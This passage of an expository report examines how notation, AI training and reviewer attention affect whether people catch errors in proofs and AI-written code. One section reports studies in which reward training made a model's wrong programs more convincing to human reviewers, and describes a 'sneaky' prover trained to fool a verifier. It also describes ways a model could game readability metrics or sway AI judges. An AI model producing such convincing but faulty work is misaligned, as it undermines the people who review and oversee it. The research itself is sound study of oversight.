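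Even the short versions do not explain why the proof works. Rubinstein used AI to help write a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The guide's second version derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other claims but proves none of them outright. A reader can follow the argument from those claims to the result but has to rely on the Lean proof for the claims themselves. This does not make the theorem less certain, but people still do not fully understand it.

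Ordinary proofs have the opposite problem. On the day of the announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Finding no problems would not have shown that the draft was correct.

### Is formal mathematics easier to read?

In his slides, de Moura claims that "Formal math is easier to read than LaTeX", the system mathematicians use to typeset ordinary papers. His reasons are that readers can click through a proof, inspect definitions and check types. In the framework's terms, he is claiming better visibility.

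He has a good point about precision. Browning and colleagues found that authors often leave conventions unstated because experts know them. For example, a "solution" to an equation can mean several things, and an author may not specify which. Sometimes the team had to ask the authors, whereas a reader of Lean can open the definition. Seven of the 50 published theorems also lacked a necessary assumption, usually a trivial one, and finding these gaps took formalisation and an audit.

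But the errors in formal collections suggest that Lean is not easy to read in every respect, since experienced reviewers passed 11 faulty statements out of 50. Readers also need to know enough Lean to understand the definitions they inspect, as the Thompson sampling example shows. This evidence does not compare the two notations directly, because the faulty statements were new drafts and the papers had already been peer reviewed.

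A more plausible version of the claim, based on the match-mismatch hypothesis from programming language research, is that Lean makes it easier to see exactly what a theorem assumes, while an ordinary paper makes it easier to see the main idea. To test this fairly, researchers could remove the same assumption from a Lean statement and its ordinary counterpart, then count how many readers of each approved it. Readers who know Lean well might do better with the formal version, and everyone else with the ordinary one.

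The answer will matter more as AI systems write more formal mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Errors in shared definitions could cause such damage. If a library defines convexity incorrectly, every theorem that uses the definition may be wrong in the same way, even though each still has a valid proof.

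## How training changes the readability of code and solutions

A language such as Lean or Python sets the rules of a notation, but an author can still write the same thing in many ways. Green and Blackwell's framework is a way to evaluate how well a fixed notation suits an activity. It doesn't account for an author whose style depends on what earlier reviewers approved.

An AI model can be such an author. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more common. If the reward comes from people's judgments, or from an automatic imitation of them, training will spread whatever style wins approval, even when the work is wrong. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing keeps the rest of the work readable. Both effects can occur without the model intending them.

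### Wrong programs that reviewers accepted more often

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training on an imperfect reward affects reviewers. They trained a small coding model on programming problems with about 34 tests each, but only the two simplest tests counted towards the reward. This was meant to imitate people in a pilot study, who usually ran two or three simple tests of their own.

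Ten students with Python experience then judged programs written before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run their own tests, and did not know which model had written it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect programs accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were wrong, over all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

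The first row covers only problems that both models got wrong, so the rise does not come from a change in which problems the model could solve. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so carelessness probably does not explain it either. Nine of the ten reviewers made more errors on the later programs, but with so few people the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

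The incorrect programs from after the training had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate routes through a program that goes up by one with each decision. An invented example shows why this could matter. A shop charges 5 for delivery, but an order that isn't heavy goes free if it totals at least 50 or comes from a member:

```
def qualifies(order):
    return order.total >= 50 or order.member

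def fee(order):
    if qualifies(order) and not order.heavy:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The same rule without the helper function might look like this:

```
def fee(order):
    if order.heavy:
        return 5
    if order.total < 50:
        if not order.member:
            return 5
    return 0
```

`fee` has a complexity of 2 in the first version and 4 in the second, if we count only the ifs. The helper function is an abstraction because it lets a reader check the rule about totals and members once and then treat it as a single thing. In the second version, the reader has to remember which conditions already hold at each line. The framework classes this as a hard mental operation, although it is easy with three conditions and much harder with a dozen inside nested loops. But a reader who trusts the name `qualifies` and never opens the helper function will miss an error inside it.

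In one pair of incorrect programs, a reviewer found the missing condition in the earlier program from its structure alone but struggled to follow the later one. This fits the framework, but the experiment doesn't show that poor readability caused the extra wrong acceptances. The later programs also passed more of the reviewers' own tests and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for first. Either difference could have raised wrong acceptances even if the style had stayed the same. To isolate readability, researchers would have to put the same fault into a plain version and a convoluted version of one program.

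Wen and colleagues also trained a model on the full set of tests. On a subset of the problems, more of its programs were correct, and the wrong-acceptance rate rose much less than it had after training with two tests. The choice of reward therefore seems to matter a lot, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of style from the other differences either.

### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that mistakes in the training set-up may have caused much of the effect. Most of their evidence concerns a second experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which a model answered questions about long stories and reviewers also became easier to mislead. The training software cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question.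 A model that can't work out the right answer can still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

Their case against the result on code is weaker. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens (words or parts of words). The limit might have cut longer programs short and made them fail their tests, so it may have favoured dense code. In the framework's terms, the training penalised diffuseness, including the space that helper functions take up.

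*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, says the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the effect on code. Wen and colleagues replied there that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and they stood by their conclusion.

The critics did not repeat the human part of either experiment, so they neither confirmed nor overturned the rise from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The rise is good evidence about one small model but weak evidence about models that can process the whole problem. If the length limit did make the code denser, this would be another way training changes readability.

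Training with an imperfect reward doesn't always make a model produce more of the errors the reward misses. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training a small coding model on 250 tasks with a standard set of tests that accepted some wrong programs. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward stayed flat during training. No human judged the programs, so the experiment doesn't show whether they became harder to review.

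Current coding agents may have the opposite fault to Wen's model. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a finding that agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code in 473 open-source projects. Kadam suggests that training may contribute, since some rewards are known to favour longer text, but nobody has tested this directly on code quality.

### Training for solutions that a weaker model can check

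Developers can also reward a model for being easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, called this checkability training. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how convincing each one was. The aim was to approach two properties:

- Completeness: the prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts its solutions.
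- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trained to fool it.

A perfectly sound verifier has a wrong-acceptance rate of zero across all possible errors. An experiment tests only a sample of those errors, so a measured rate of zero does not establish soundness. People are also less predictable than the verifiers in definitions of soundness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person may misjudge even a prescribed check.

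In each round of training, the verifier first learned from solutions labelled correct or incorrect. The prover then trained in two roles, a helpful one rewarded for correct and convincing solutions and a "sneaky" one rewarded for incorrect but convincing solutions. The verifier's training data in the next round included examples from both roles, so the verifier gradually became harder to fool.

The exact reward shows how this could change a model's style. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to one problem, and the verifier's scores, measured from their average, are 2, 1, −1 and −2 (the scores are invented):

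| Score relative to average | Is the solution correct? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 2 |
| 1 | No | −1 |
| −1 | Yes | −1 |
| −2 | No | −1 |

The third solution is correct, but it gets the same penalty as the two wrong ones because the verifier scored it as less convincing than average. The prover therefore has to write solutions that are both correct and easy to follow.

To test whether checkability training helped people, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds for each solution. A model trained only to get the right answer wrote longer and longer solutions, often solving a problem several ways, until they were largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility*, people made nearly twice as many errors on such solutions as on less optimised ones. When the model was trained for checkability, people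 became faster and more accurate over successive rounds of training. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems.

Training a model to write checkable solutions can make it less accurate, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that a model trained this way got roughly 60 per cent of problems right, compared with 80 per cent for one trained only for correct answers. At those rates, 100 problems would produce 40 wrong solutions instead of 20, so fewer errors would get through only if the share of wrong solutions a reviewer accepts fell by more than half. If that share fell only from 30 to 20 per cent, the reviewer would accept eight wrong solutions instead of six.

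It isn't clear how far the rate fell. The main results combine correct and incorrect solutions, so people's accuracy could rise simply because they rejected fewer correct ones. The test of whether the sneaky solutions fooled people was a pilot with ten participants, who became less accurate over the rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

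The method also depended on the verifier's size, and worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable with a much smaller verifier, and the solutions were hard to read with one as large as the prover. So a small model is not automatically a good substitute for a human reader.

### Can a model avoid the tax?

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model find the answer and another write it up. Kim and Lee tried this, using a "solver" trained only for correctness and a "translator" that turned each solution into a checkable form. The solver got 57.0 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems right, and the translated solutions were right for 56.9 per cent. A model trained with a method close to the original got 22.3 per cent. Kim and Lee note that this model could not reason before writing its solution,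 which may account for part of the gap.

The translator had to keep the solver's answer even when it was wrong. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the translator is then in effect trying to trick the verifier into accepting that answer, so the verifier still has to catch the solver's mistakes. They also narrowed the definition of completeness to require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct. This makes it possible to measure how readable a model's solutions are separately from how many problems it solves.

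The study did not test the translations on people, and its models were small and already old. The same division of work might suit code, with one model writing a program and another making it readable. But the rewritten program is the one that would run, so it would need testing again because the rewriting could break working code.

More recent evidence suggests that accuracy and legibility sometimes conflict in reasoning models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models progressively longer pieces of reasoning from 12 larger models and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. The more accurate large models tended to produce less useful reasoning, though the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the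 most accurate and ranked first.

Longer reasoning was sometimes more useful. Gemma-3-12B used 686 tokens on average and ranked seventh, while a model that used 5,716 ranked second. As with the longer edition of the Riemann proof, the extra text may have justified its length. But these readers were AI models, and people might stop reading long before the end.

### Could developers train models on the dimensions?

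If rewards shape style, developers could try to reward good values on the cognitive dimensions. They would first have to turn each dimension into something a computer can measure, and a model could then improve the measurement without making its code any clearer. The measures below are this report's suggestions:

| Dimension | Possible measure | How code could score well without being clear |
|---|---|---|
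| Abstraction | Number of helper functions | Split one calculation between `step1` and `step2` |
| Hard mental operations | Cyclomatic complexity | Replace decisions with a dense formula |
| Diffuseness | Number of lines | Put several operations on each line |
| Secondary notation | Number of comments | Repeat in words what each line does |
| Role-expressiveness | An AI judge's rating of the names | Give a function a clear name that doesn't fit what it does |

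For example, the delivery rule can be written without any ifs:

```
def fee(order):
    return 5 * (order.heavy or order.total < 50 and not order.member)
```

A measure that counts only ifs gives this version the lowest possible complexity, 1. But the reader has to know that Python evaluates `and` before `or` and treats `True` as 1 in multiplication. Counting `and` and `or` as decisions would fix this problem, but a model might then find another way to lower its score.

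Kadam found that when researchers optimised a single automatic measure of quality, some fixes passed the tool's checks but did not satisfy human reviewers, and some models learned to write trivial code. Using an AI judge instead is also risky. In one study Kadam cites, AI readability ratings correlated with people's ratings at only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) describes how comments implying that an expert wrote the code can sway such judges without changing what the program does.

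Combining several measures may work better. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) presents a reward that combines automatic code analysis with checks that the code works, which should stop an empty program from scoring well. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) describes a model trained on a broad set of quality measures. In a blind comparison, experts preferred its code to that of a model trained without those measures, and its programs were at least as likely to be correct.

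That is encouraging evidence that training can improve how code looks to people. But the experts chose the better of two answers and did not search for faults, and people may not find more errors in code they prefer. A neat style can even remove a clue that the author was careless.

A single target would also suit some readers better than others. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) emphasises that readability depends on the reader as well as the program. An expert may find short code easy to check, while a beginner needs the intermediate steps. Some dimensions, such as visibility, also depend partly on the review screen, which the model writing the code usually doesn't control.

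Developers would probably do better to reward what readers can do with the code and use the dimensions to investigate failures. They could plant faults in a model's programs and reward the styles in which a smaller model finds the most faults. They could then give similar programs to people who had no part in the training and count the faults they miss. If the smaller model got better at finding faults but the people did not, developers could use the dimensions to look for causes, such as conditions that a computer can track easily and a person cannot.

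## What expertise and limited time change

How easy a notation is to review depends partly on the reviewer. People with different training notice different things on the same screen, and few have time to look at everything.

### Reading layout is a skill

Marian Petre observed expert electronics designers and novice LabVIEW programmers at work. Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues report in *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams* that the electronics experts recognised when a diagram's author had placed related parts together, and used these groupings. The LabVIEW novices seemed unaware of such groupings. The experts also chose strategies that suited the question, while the novices sometimes changed strategy halfway through a task.

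So layout that carries meaning for one reader can be decoration to another. In *Why looking isn't always seeing* (1995), Petre concluded that the choice between text and graphics matters less than how well a representation supports the conventions experts expect. Her comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the two groups worked with different notations. Layout conventions for circuit diagrams had developed over decades, whereas LabVIEW was fairly new, so its programs may have contained fewer groupings worth noticing.

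Readers of text differ in a similar way. *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers* (Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck, 2002) examines "beacons", surface features that help a reader recognise what a program does. For example, lines that swap two values often mean a program is sorting. More experienced programmers concentrated on the important areas of a program, while novices hardly distinguished between areas.

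A review screen could help novices understand a program by highlighting its beacons, or important lines. But a reviewer also has to find what is wrong with the program. An expert who recognises a sorting program from its swap, for example, might not check that the loop around it starts in the right place.

### Help that gets in the way

Aids that beginners need can be a burden to experts. Blackwell and colleagues describe a 1989 study in which Curtis and others gave professional Fortran programmers documentation in nine formats, which combined three kinds of wording (ordinary prose, a restricted language and symbols) with three page layouts. Prose was the least effective wording for most tasks. A plain-language description that lets a shop owner check a program may therefore slow down a programmer, although the study did not include beginners for comparison.

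Slava Kalyuga and colleagues made that comparison in 1998 with trainee electricians. Inexperienced trainees learned more from circuit diagrams with written explanations built in, while more experienced trainees did better with the diagrams alone. The explanations probably hindered the experienced trainees, who had to read them and match them to what they already knew. The researchers measured learning, so it is an assumption that the same reversal would occur when people look for errors.

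*Cognitive Questions in Software Visualisation* (Petre, Blackwell and Green, 1998) adds that experts often reject other people's diagrams because they take effort to learn. Before relying on a new display, an expert wants to know what it leaves out and when not to use it, and may decide that finding out would take too long. The same experts will build their own tool for a single problem. These claims rest largely on Petre's observations, but they could explain why professionals do not adopt a display that helps students in a laboratory.

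One compromise is to let reviewers hide the explanations, but reviewers, especially beginners, may misjudge when they can do without them.

### Notation, subject and intention

A reviewer may need at least three kinds of expertise: knowledge of what the notation means, how the subject works, and what the user wanted. A person can have any one of these without the others.

Suppose a company that makes cone-shaped paper cups asks an AI to calculate how much each cup holds. The AI adds a line to some existing formulas (the example is invented):

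```
cylinder = pi * r**2 * h
cone     = pi * r**2 * h / 2
```

The layout is excellent. The formulas line up, so a reader can see at a glance that they differ only in the "/ 2". But a cone holds a third as much as a cylinder of the same width and height, so the line should end in "/ 3". For a cup with a radius of 3 centimetres and a height of 4, the program gives about 57 cubic centimetres instead of 38. Somebody who remembers the rule will spot the mistake immediately. Anyone else will see only that the program treats a cone as half a cylinder, which sounds reasonable.

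| Kind of knowledge | What the reviewer needs to know here | What a display could add |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | `r**2` means r squared | A translation into ordinary mathematics |
| Subject | A cone is a third of a cylinder | A trusted formula or a measured cup to compare with |
| Intention | Whether people fill the cup to the brim or to a line below it | The original request, if it settles the question |

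Translating the code would let more people read it but would not help them with the other two rows. The company wanted the volume up to the line, so a mathematician could correct the formula and still approve a program that calculates the wrong quantity.

A better translation also would not have helped the marketing professionals who overlooked holidays in a sales analysis. When a study finds that "experts" did no better than beginners, it helps to ask whether they had the kind of knowledge needed to catch the errors.

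### How scientists and students check AI-written code

Scientists usually know their subject and what they want, but often work in programming languages they know only slightly. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025) surveyed 199 researchers at one American university who used AI for programming, and interviewed 14 of them. The median respondent had six years of programming experience, but 53 per cent used more than one language, often because a new laboratory or a colleague required it.

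Eleven of the 14 said they checked AI-written code by running it and inspecting the output. Only two mentioned an explicit approach to testing. Four relied at least partly on the AI's own explanations, including one who accepted an unfamiliar function because the AI "gave a good paragraph about it". Most were confident they could catch errors.

O'Brien nevertheless found three cases where they had missed something:

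- One researcher asked for a program that followed the signal-processing steps in a published paper. The program smoothed the data over a window twice as long as it should have been. It also contained a section labelled "merge close bursts" that merged nothing. The researcher noticed neither problem until O'Brien asked about the code.
- Another asked which of two attention checks to use in an online experiment. ChatGPT recommended one for its style and error handling. But the two did different things: one told participants to turn up the volume and try again, while the other didn't mention volume and allowed up to two more attempts.
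- A third asked for a new feature in a program that controlled cameras. ChatGPT returned the program with the feature added and the lines that switched on the cameras removed. The researcher found out the next day that the cameras had recorded nothing overnight.

A diff might have prevented the third error, because it would have marked the missing lines. But only about 29 per cent of the survey respondents had tried an AI assistant inside their editor, and most used a chat window that gave them only a new version. In the first case, a display could have shown the published steps and the code side by side, though the label would still have misled anyone who trusted it. In the second case, ChatGPT treated a question about intention as one about style.

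O'Brien acknowledges that three cases do not give an error rate. For comparison, he cites a study by Kabir and others in which programmers overlooked incorrect information in 39 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. The study used an early model, so the faults in current answers may be different and harder to see.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much larger sample, 2,636 sessions by 917 students in an introductory C course. Students described a program in words, and an AI wrote it. If the program passed the hidden tests, the system usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug, such as a loop that started in the wrong place. If it failed, students saw it unchanged. They didn't know whether a bug had been inserted or was already in the AI's program.

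When the system had planted a bug, students more often edited the code directly, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. When the program had failed without a planted bug, they more often rewrote the request, for instance by adding a missing condition. They seem to have distinguished fairly well between faults in the code and faults in their request. The planted bugs were also easier to repair, because each program had been correct until the system added the bug.

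But the system told students which test had failed. The experiment therefore shows how they repaired programs they knew to be wrong, whereas reviewers have the harder problem of noticing that something is wrong. O'Brien cites an earlier study of 24 less experienced programmers that recorded eight cases of people accepting AI-written code without checking it.

### Attention as an investment

The camera researcher did not compare the two versions, despite having seen ChatGPT remove lines before. O'Brien suggests that expectations about effort may explain this choice. People constantly weigh effort now against trouble later, and Blackwell and Green, in *Investment of Attention as an Analytic Approach to Cognitive Dimensions*, propose that these trade-offs underlie many of the dimensions.

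In their model, each possible action has an estimated value, an estimated demand on attention and an estimated risk of wasted effort. A programmer who has forgotten the order of a function's inputs can look it up, or guess and wait for an error message. A reader of *War and Peace* can stop to draw a family tree, which takes time but prevents confusion later. Weighing the options also takes attention, so people consider only a few.

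The same reasoning can be written as a calculation, which applies the model but is not in the paper. Suppose a reviewer sees the name `DISCOUNT` and wonders whether to open the settings file. Opening it takes 30 seconds, and somebody would lose two hours to a missed fault. If the reviewer thinks one such setting in 100 is wrong, looking saves 72 seconds on average (7,200 ÷ 100), so it is worthwhile. If the reviewer thinks it is one in 500, looking saves only about 14 seconds, less than the time it takes to open the file. But if the screen already shows the setting and reading it takes five seconds, looking is worthwhile even at one in 500.

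Poor visibility, poor juxtaposability and hard mental operations can therefore all be measured by the effort they add to a check. Blackwell and Green describe an imaginary programmer, Sue, who works from a printed diagram in which red arrows have a special meaning. Because the printout is black and white, she has to open the diagram on screen whenever she meets one of these arrows to see its colour. Keeping the diagram beside her code would make each check easier.

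The sum depends on the reviewer's estimates, which may be badly wrong. It also matters who has to deal with a mistake. Blackwell and Green point out that in larger groups the benefit often goes to someone other than the person who made the effort. A reviewer who spends the 30 seconds may save a colleague in another department two hours, and a reviewer who counts only their own time will skip the check.

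Blackwell and Green call their choice of underlying characteristics "rather conjectural". They were building a simulation of someone correcting a repeated spelling mistake, who could fix each occurrence by hand or use search and replace, but the paper doesn't compare the simulation with real people. The model is more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting what a particular reviewer will do.

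### Does cheaper checking lead to more checking?

If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, they should accept fewer wrong answers when checking becomes easier. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with a total of 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants tried to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers defined overreliance as agreeing with the AI when it was wrong.

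When mazes were hard to solve alone, people relied on the AI less blindly if it gave an explanation that was easy to check. Explanations that took more effort to follow helped less. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced overreliance. These results support the idea that people decide how hard to check, and that part of what looks like blind trust is reluctance to make the effort.

Later studies of AI agents are less encouraging. The combined display for Magentic-UI and the live web pages in HANSEL both made checking faster, but neither clearly increased the number of wrong answers people caught. One explanation is that people can tell whether a path drawn through a maze is correct by looking for crossed walls, while a web page with a ticket price leaves much more to check. People may also spend the time they save on something else, which is sensible if they think the answer is probably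 right.

Designers can instead make careless approval require more effort, but this has had mixed results. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Buçinca and others in which interventions that forced people to think reduced overreliance, but people liked them less. Ghosh's questions about AI plans did not significantly change how often people accepted faulty work.

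In an experiment with 82 student programmers, Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared ordinary AI-written code with seven techniques that added friction, such as making students type over each line, put scrambled lines in order or find errors the AI had inserted. In one technique that worked well, the AI asked what each step should do before revealing the code for it. In a second experiment, with 42 students, this technique brought students' opinion of their own ability closer to their real ability without increasing their mental load. This result is relevant to the worry that reviewers overestimate their understanding, but the researchers tested whether students could later write similar code alone, not whether they found more faults.

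Time pressure may cancel the benefit. In another experiment, 38 software engineering students had 25 minutes for a set of Python tasks. Half used a version of GitHub Copilot that highlighted code pasted from an AI, commented on their code line by line and made them type out its suggestions by hand. They did not differ significantly from the other half in mental load, confidence or the number of tasks completed. Most of the students using this version ignored or did not notice the highlighting and comments, and many found the typing frustrating. The experiment did not count missed faults either, but warnings are unlikely to help people find more faults if they go unnoticed.

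### Forty changes in two hours

A reviewer with limited time has to choose between reading a few things carefully and reading everything quickly. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reviewer has 120 minutes to review 40 AI-written changes, and 5 per cent of such changes are faulty. On average, two of the 40 will be faulty.

If the reviewer spends ten minutes on each change and detects 70 per cent of the faults, they have time for only 12 changes. Those contain 0.6 faults on average, so the reviewer catches 0.42. At three minutes each, with a detection rate of 40 per cent, the reviewer gets through all 40 changes and catches 0.8. If a better layout raises the detection rate at that speed to 55 per cent, the reviewer catches 1.1.

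The careful reader does better when an experiment counts only the changes people read, with a wrong-acceptance rate of 30 per cent compared with 60 per cent for the quick reader. But if the team approves the 28 changes the careful reader did not read, 79 per cent of all the faults get through. If those changes wait until tomorrow instead, careful reading is less risky but the queue grows.

The ranking also depends on the other assumptions:

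| Assumption | Ten minutes each | Three minutes each | Three minutes each, better layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.42 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Faults are subtle, so quick reading finds 15%, or 30% with the layout | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| The careful reader picks the 12 riskiest changes, which contain 80% of the faults | 1.12 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| The layout takes two extra minutes per change to read | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

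Quick reading beats careful reading of 12 random changes if it finds more than 21 per cent of the faults. Knowing where to look can help as much as a better layout, but the careful reader must choose 12 changes that contain over 57 per cent of the faults to beat the quick reader with the ordinary layout. The last row shows that a display can increase the number of faults people find in each change but reduce the number they find in a day. With a detection rate of 55 per cent, the new layout stops being worthwhile once a change takes more than about four minutes to read.

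Friction has the same problem. If it adds one minute per change, a reviewer has time for 30 changes instead of 40, so the detection rate would have to rise from 40 to about 53 per cent to catch as many faults as before.

The 15-point gain from a better layout is probably the most optimistic of these numbers, since several of the displays researchers have tested produced no clear gain. The calculation also treats all faults as equally serious. If one of the 40 changes handles payments, it may deserve half an hour even if the other 39 get less time. A reviewer who reads quickly may also send back more changes that have no faults, which takes up other people's time.

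### Rare faults and long sessions

In the budget, the detection rate doesn't depend on how rare the faults are or how long the reviewer has been working. Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, gives reasons to doubt both assumptions.

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff inspect luggage. People missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

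People who rarely find anything tend to give up sooner and answer "no" more readily. The investment model would predict this if reviewers learn from experience, because each check that finds nothing makes the next seem less worthwhile. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suggested that some misses are less worrying, because people often realised they had answered too quickly. When people could correct their last answer, they missed far fewer targets. A review tool could similarly let people withdraw an approval within a minute or two of giving it.

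It isn't clear how well these results apply to code or proofs. Reviewers set their own pace and have to understand what they read, unlike someone watching a dial. The developers in Baum's experiment did about as well on their last change as on the one before it, so reviewers don't necessarily tire in a short session. But someone approving the fortieth similar change of the afternoon is probably more like Mackworth's observers.

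Better AI can reduce the number of faults that get through review even if it also lowers the detection rate. If the share of faulty changes fell from 5 to 1 per cent, and the quick reader's detection rate halved to 20 per cent as a result, 0.32 faults would get through on average instead of 1.2. The danger is greater when each remaining fault is more serious, or when a team still counts on review to catch most faults.

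Notation can make faults easier for a tired reader to see. It can also reduce the routine text between the places where a reader has to think. Some faults are better caught without relying on a person's attention at all. A program that rejects any discount outside the range from 0 to 1 will catch the value 15 as easily on the last change of the day as on the first.

But no layout affects how rarely faults occur. Teams could raise the fault rate artificially by planting faults, using a system like Pădurean's, and telling reviewers about each one as soon as they had given their verdict. With six extra faulty changes in the batch, an average of eight out of 46 would be faulty, or about 17 per cent instead of 5. The team would also learn how often its reviewers detect the kinds of fault it planted. However, reviewers would have about 2.6 minutes for each change instead of three, and somebody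 would have to make sure that every planted fault was removed before the code went into use.
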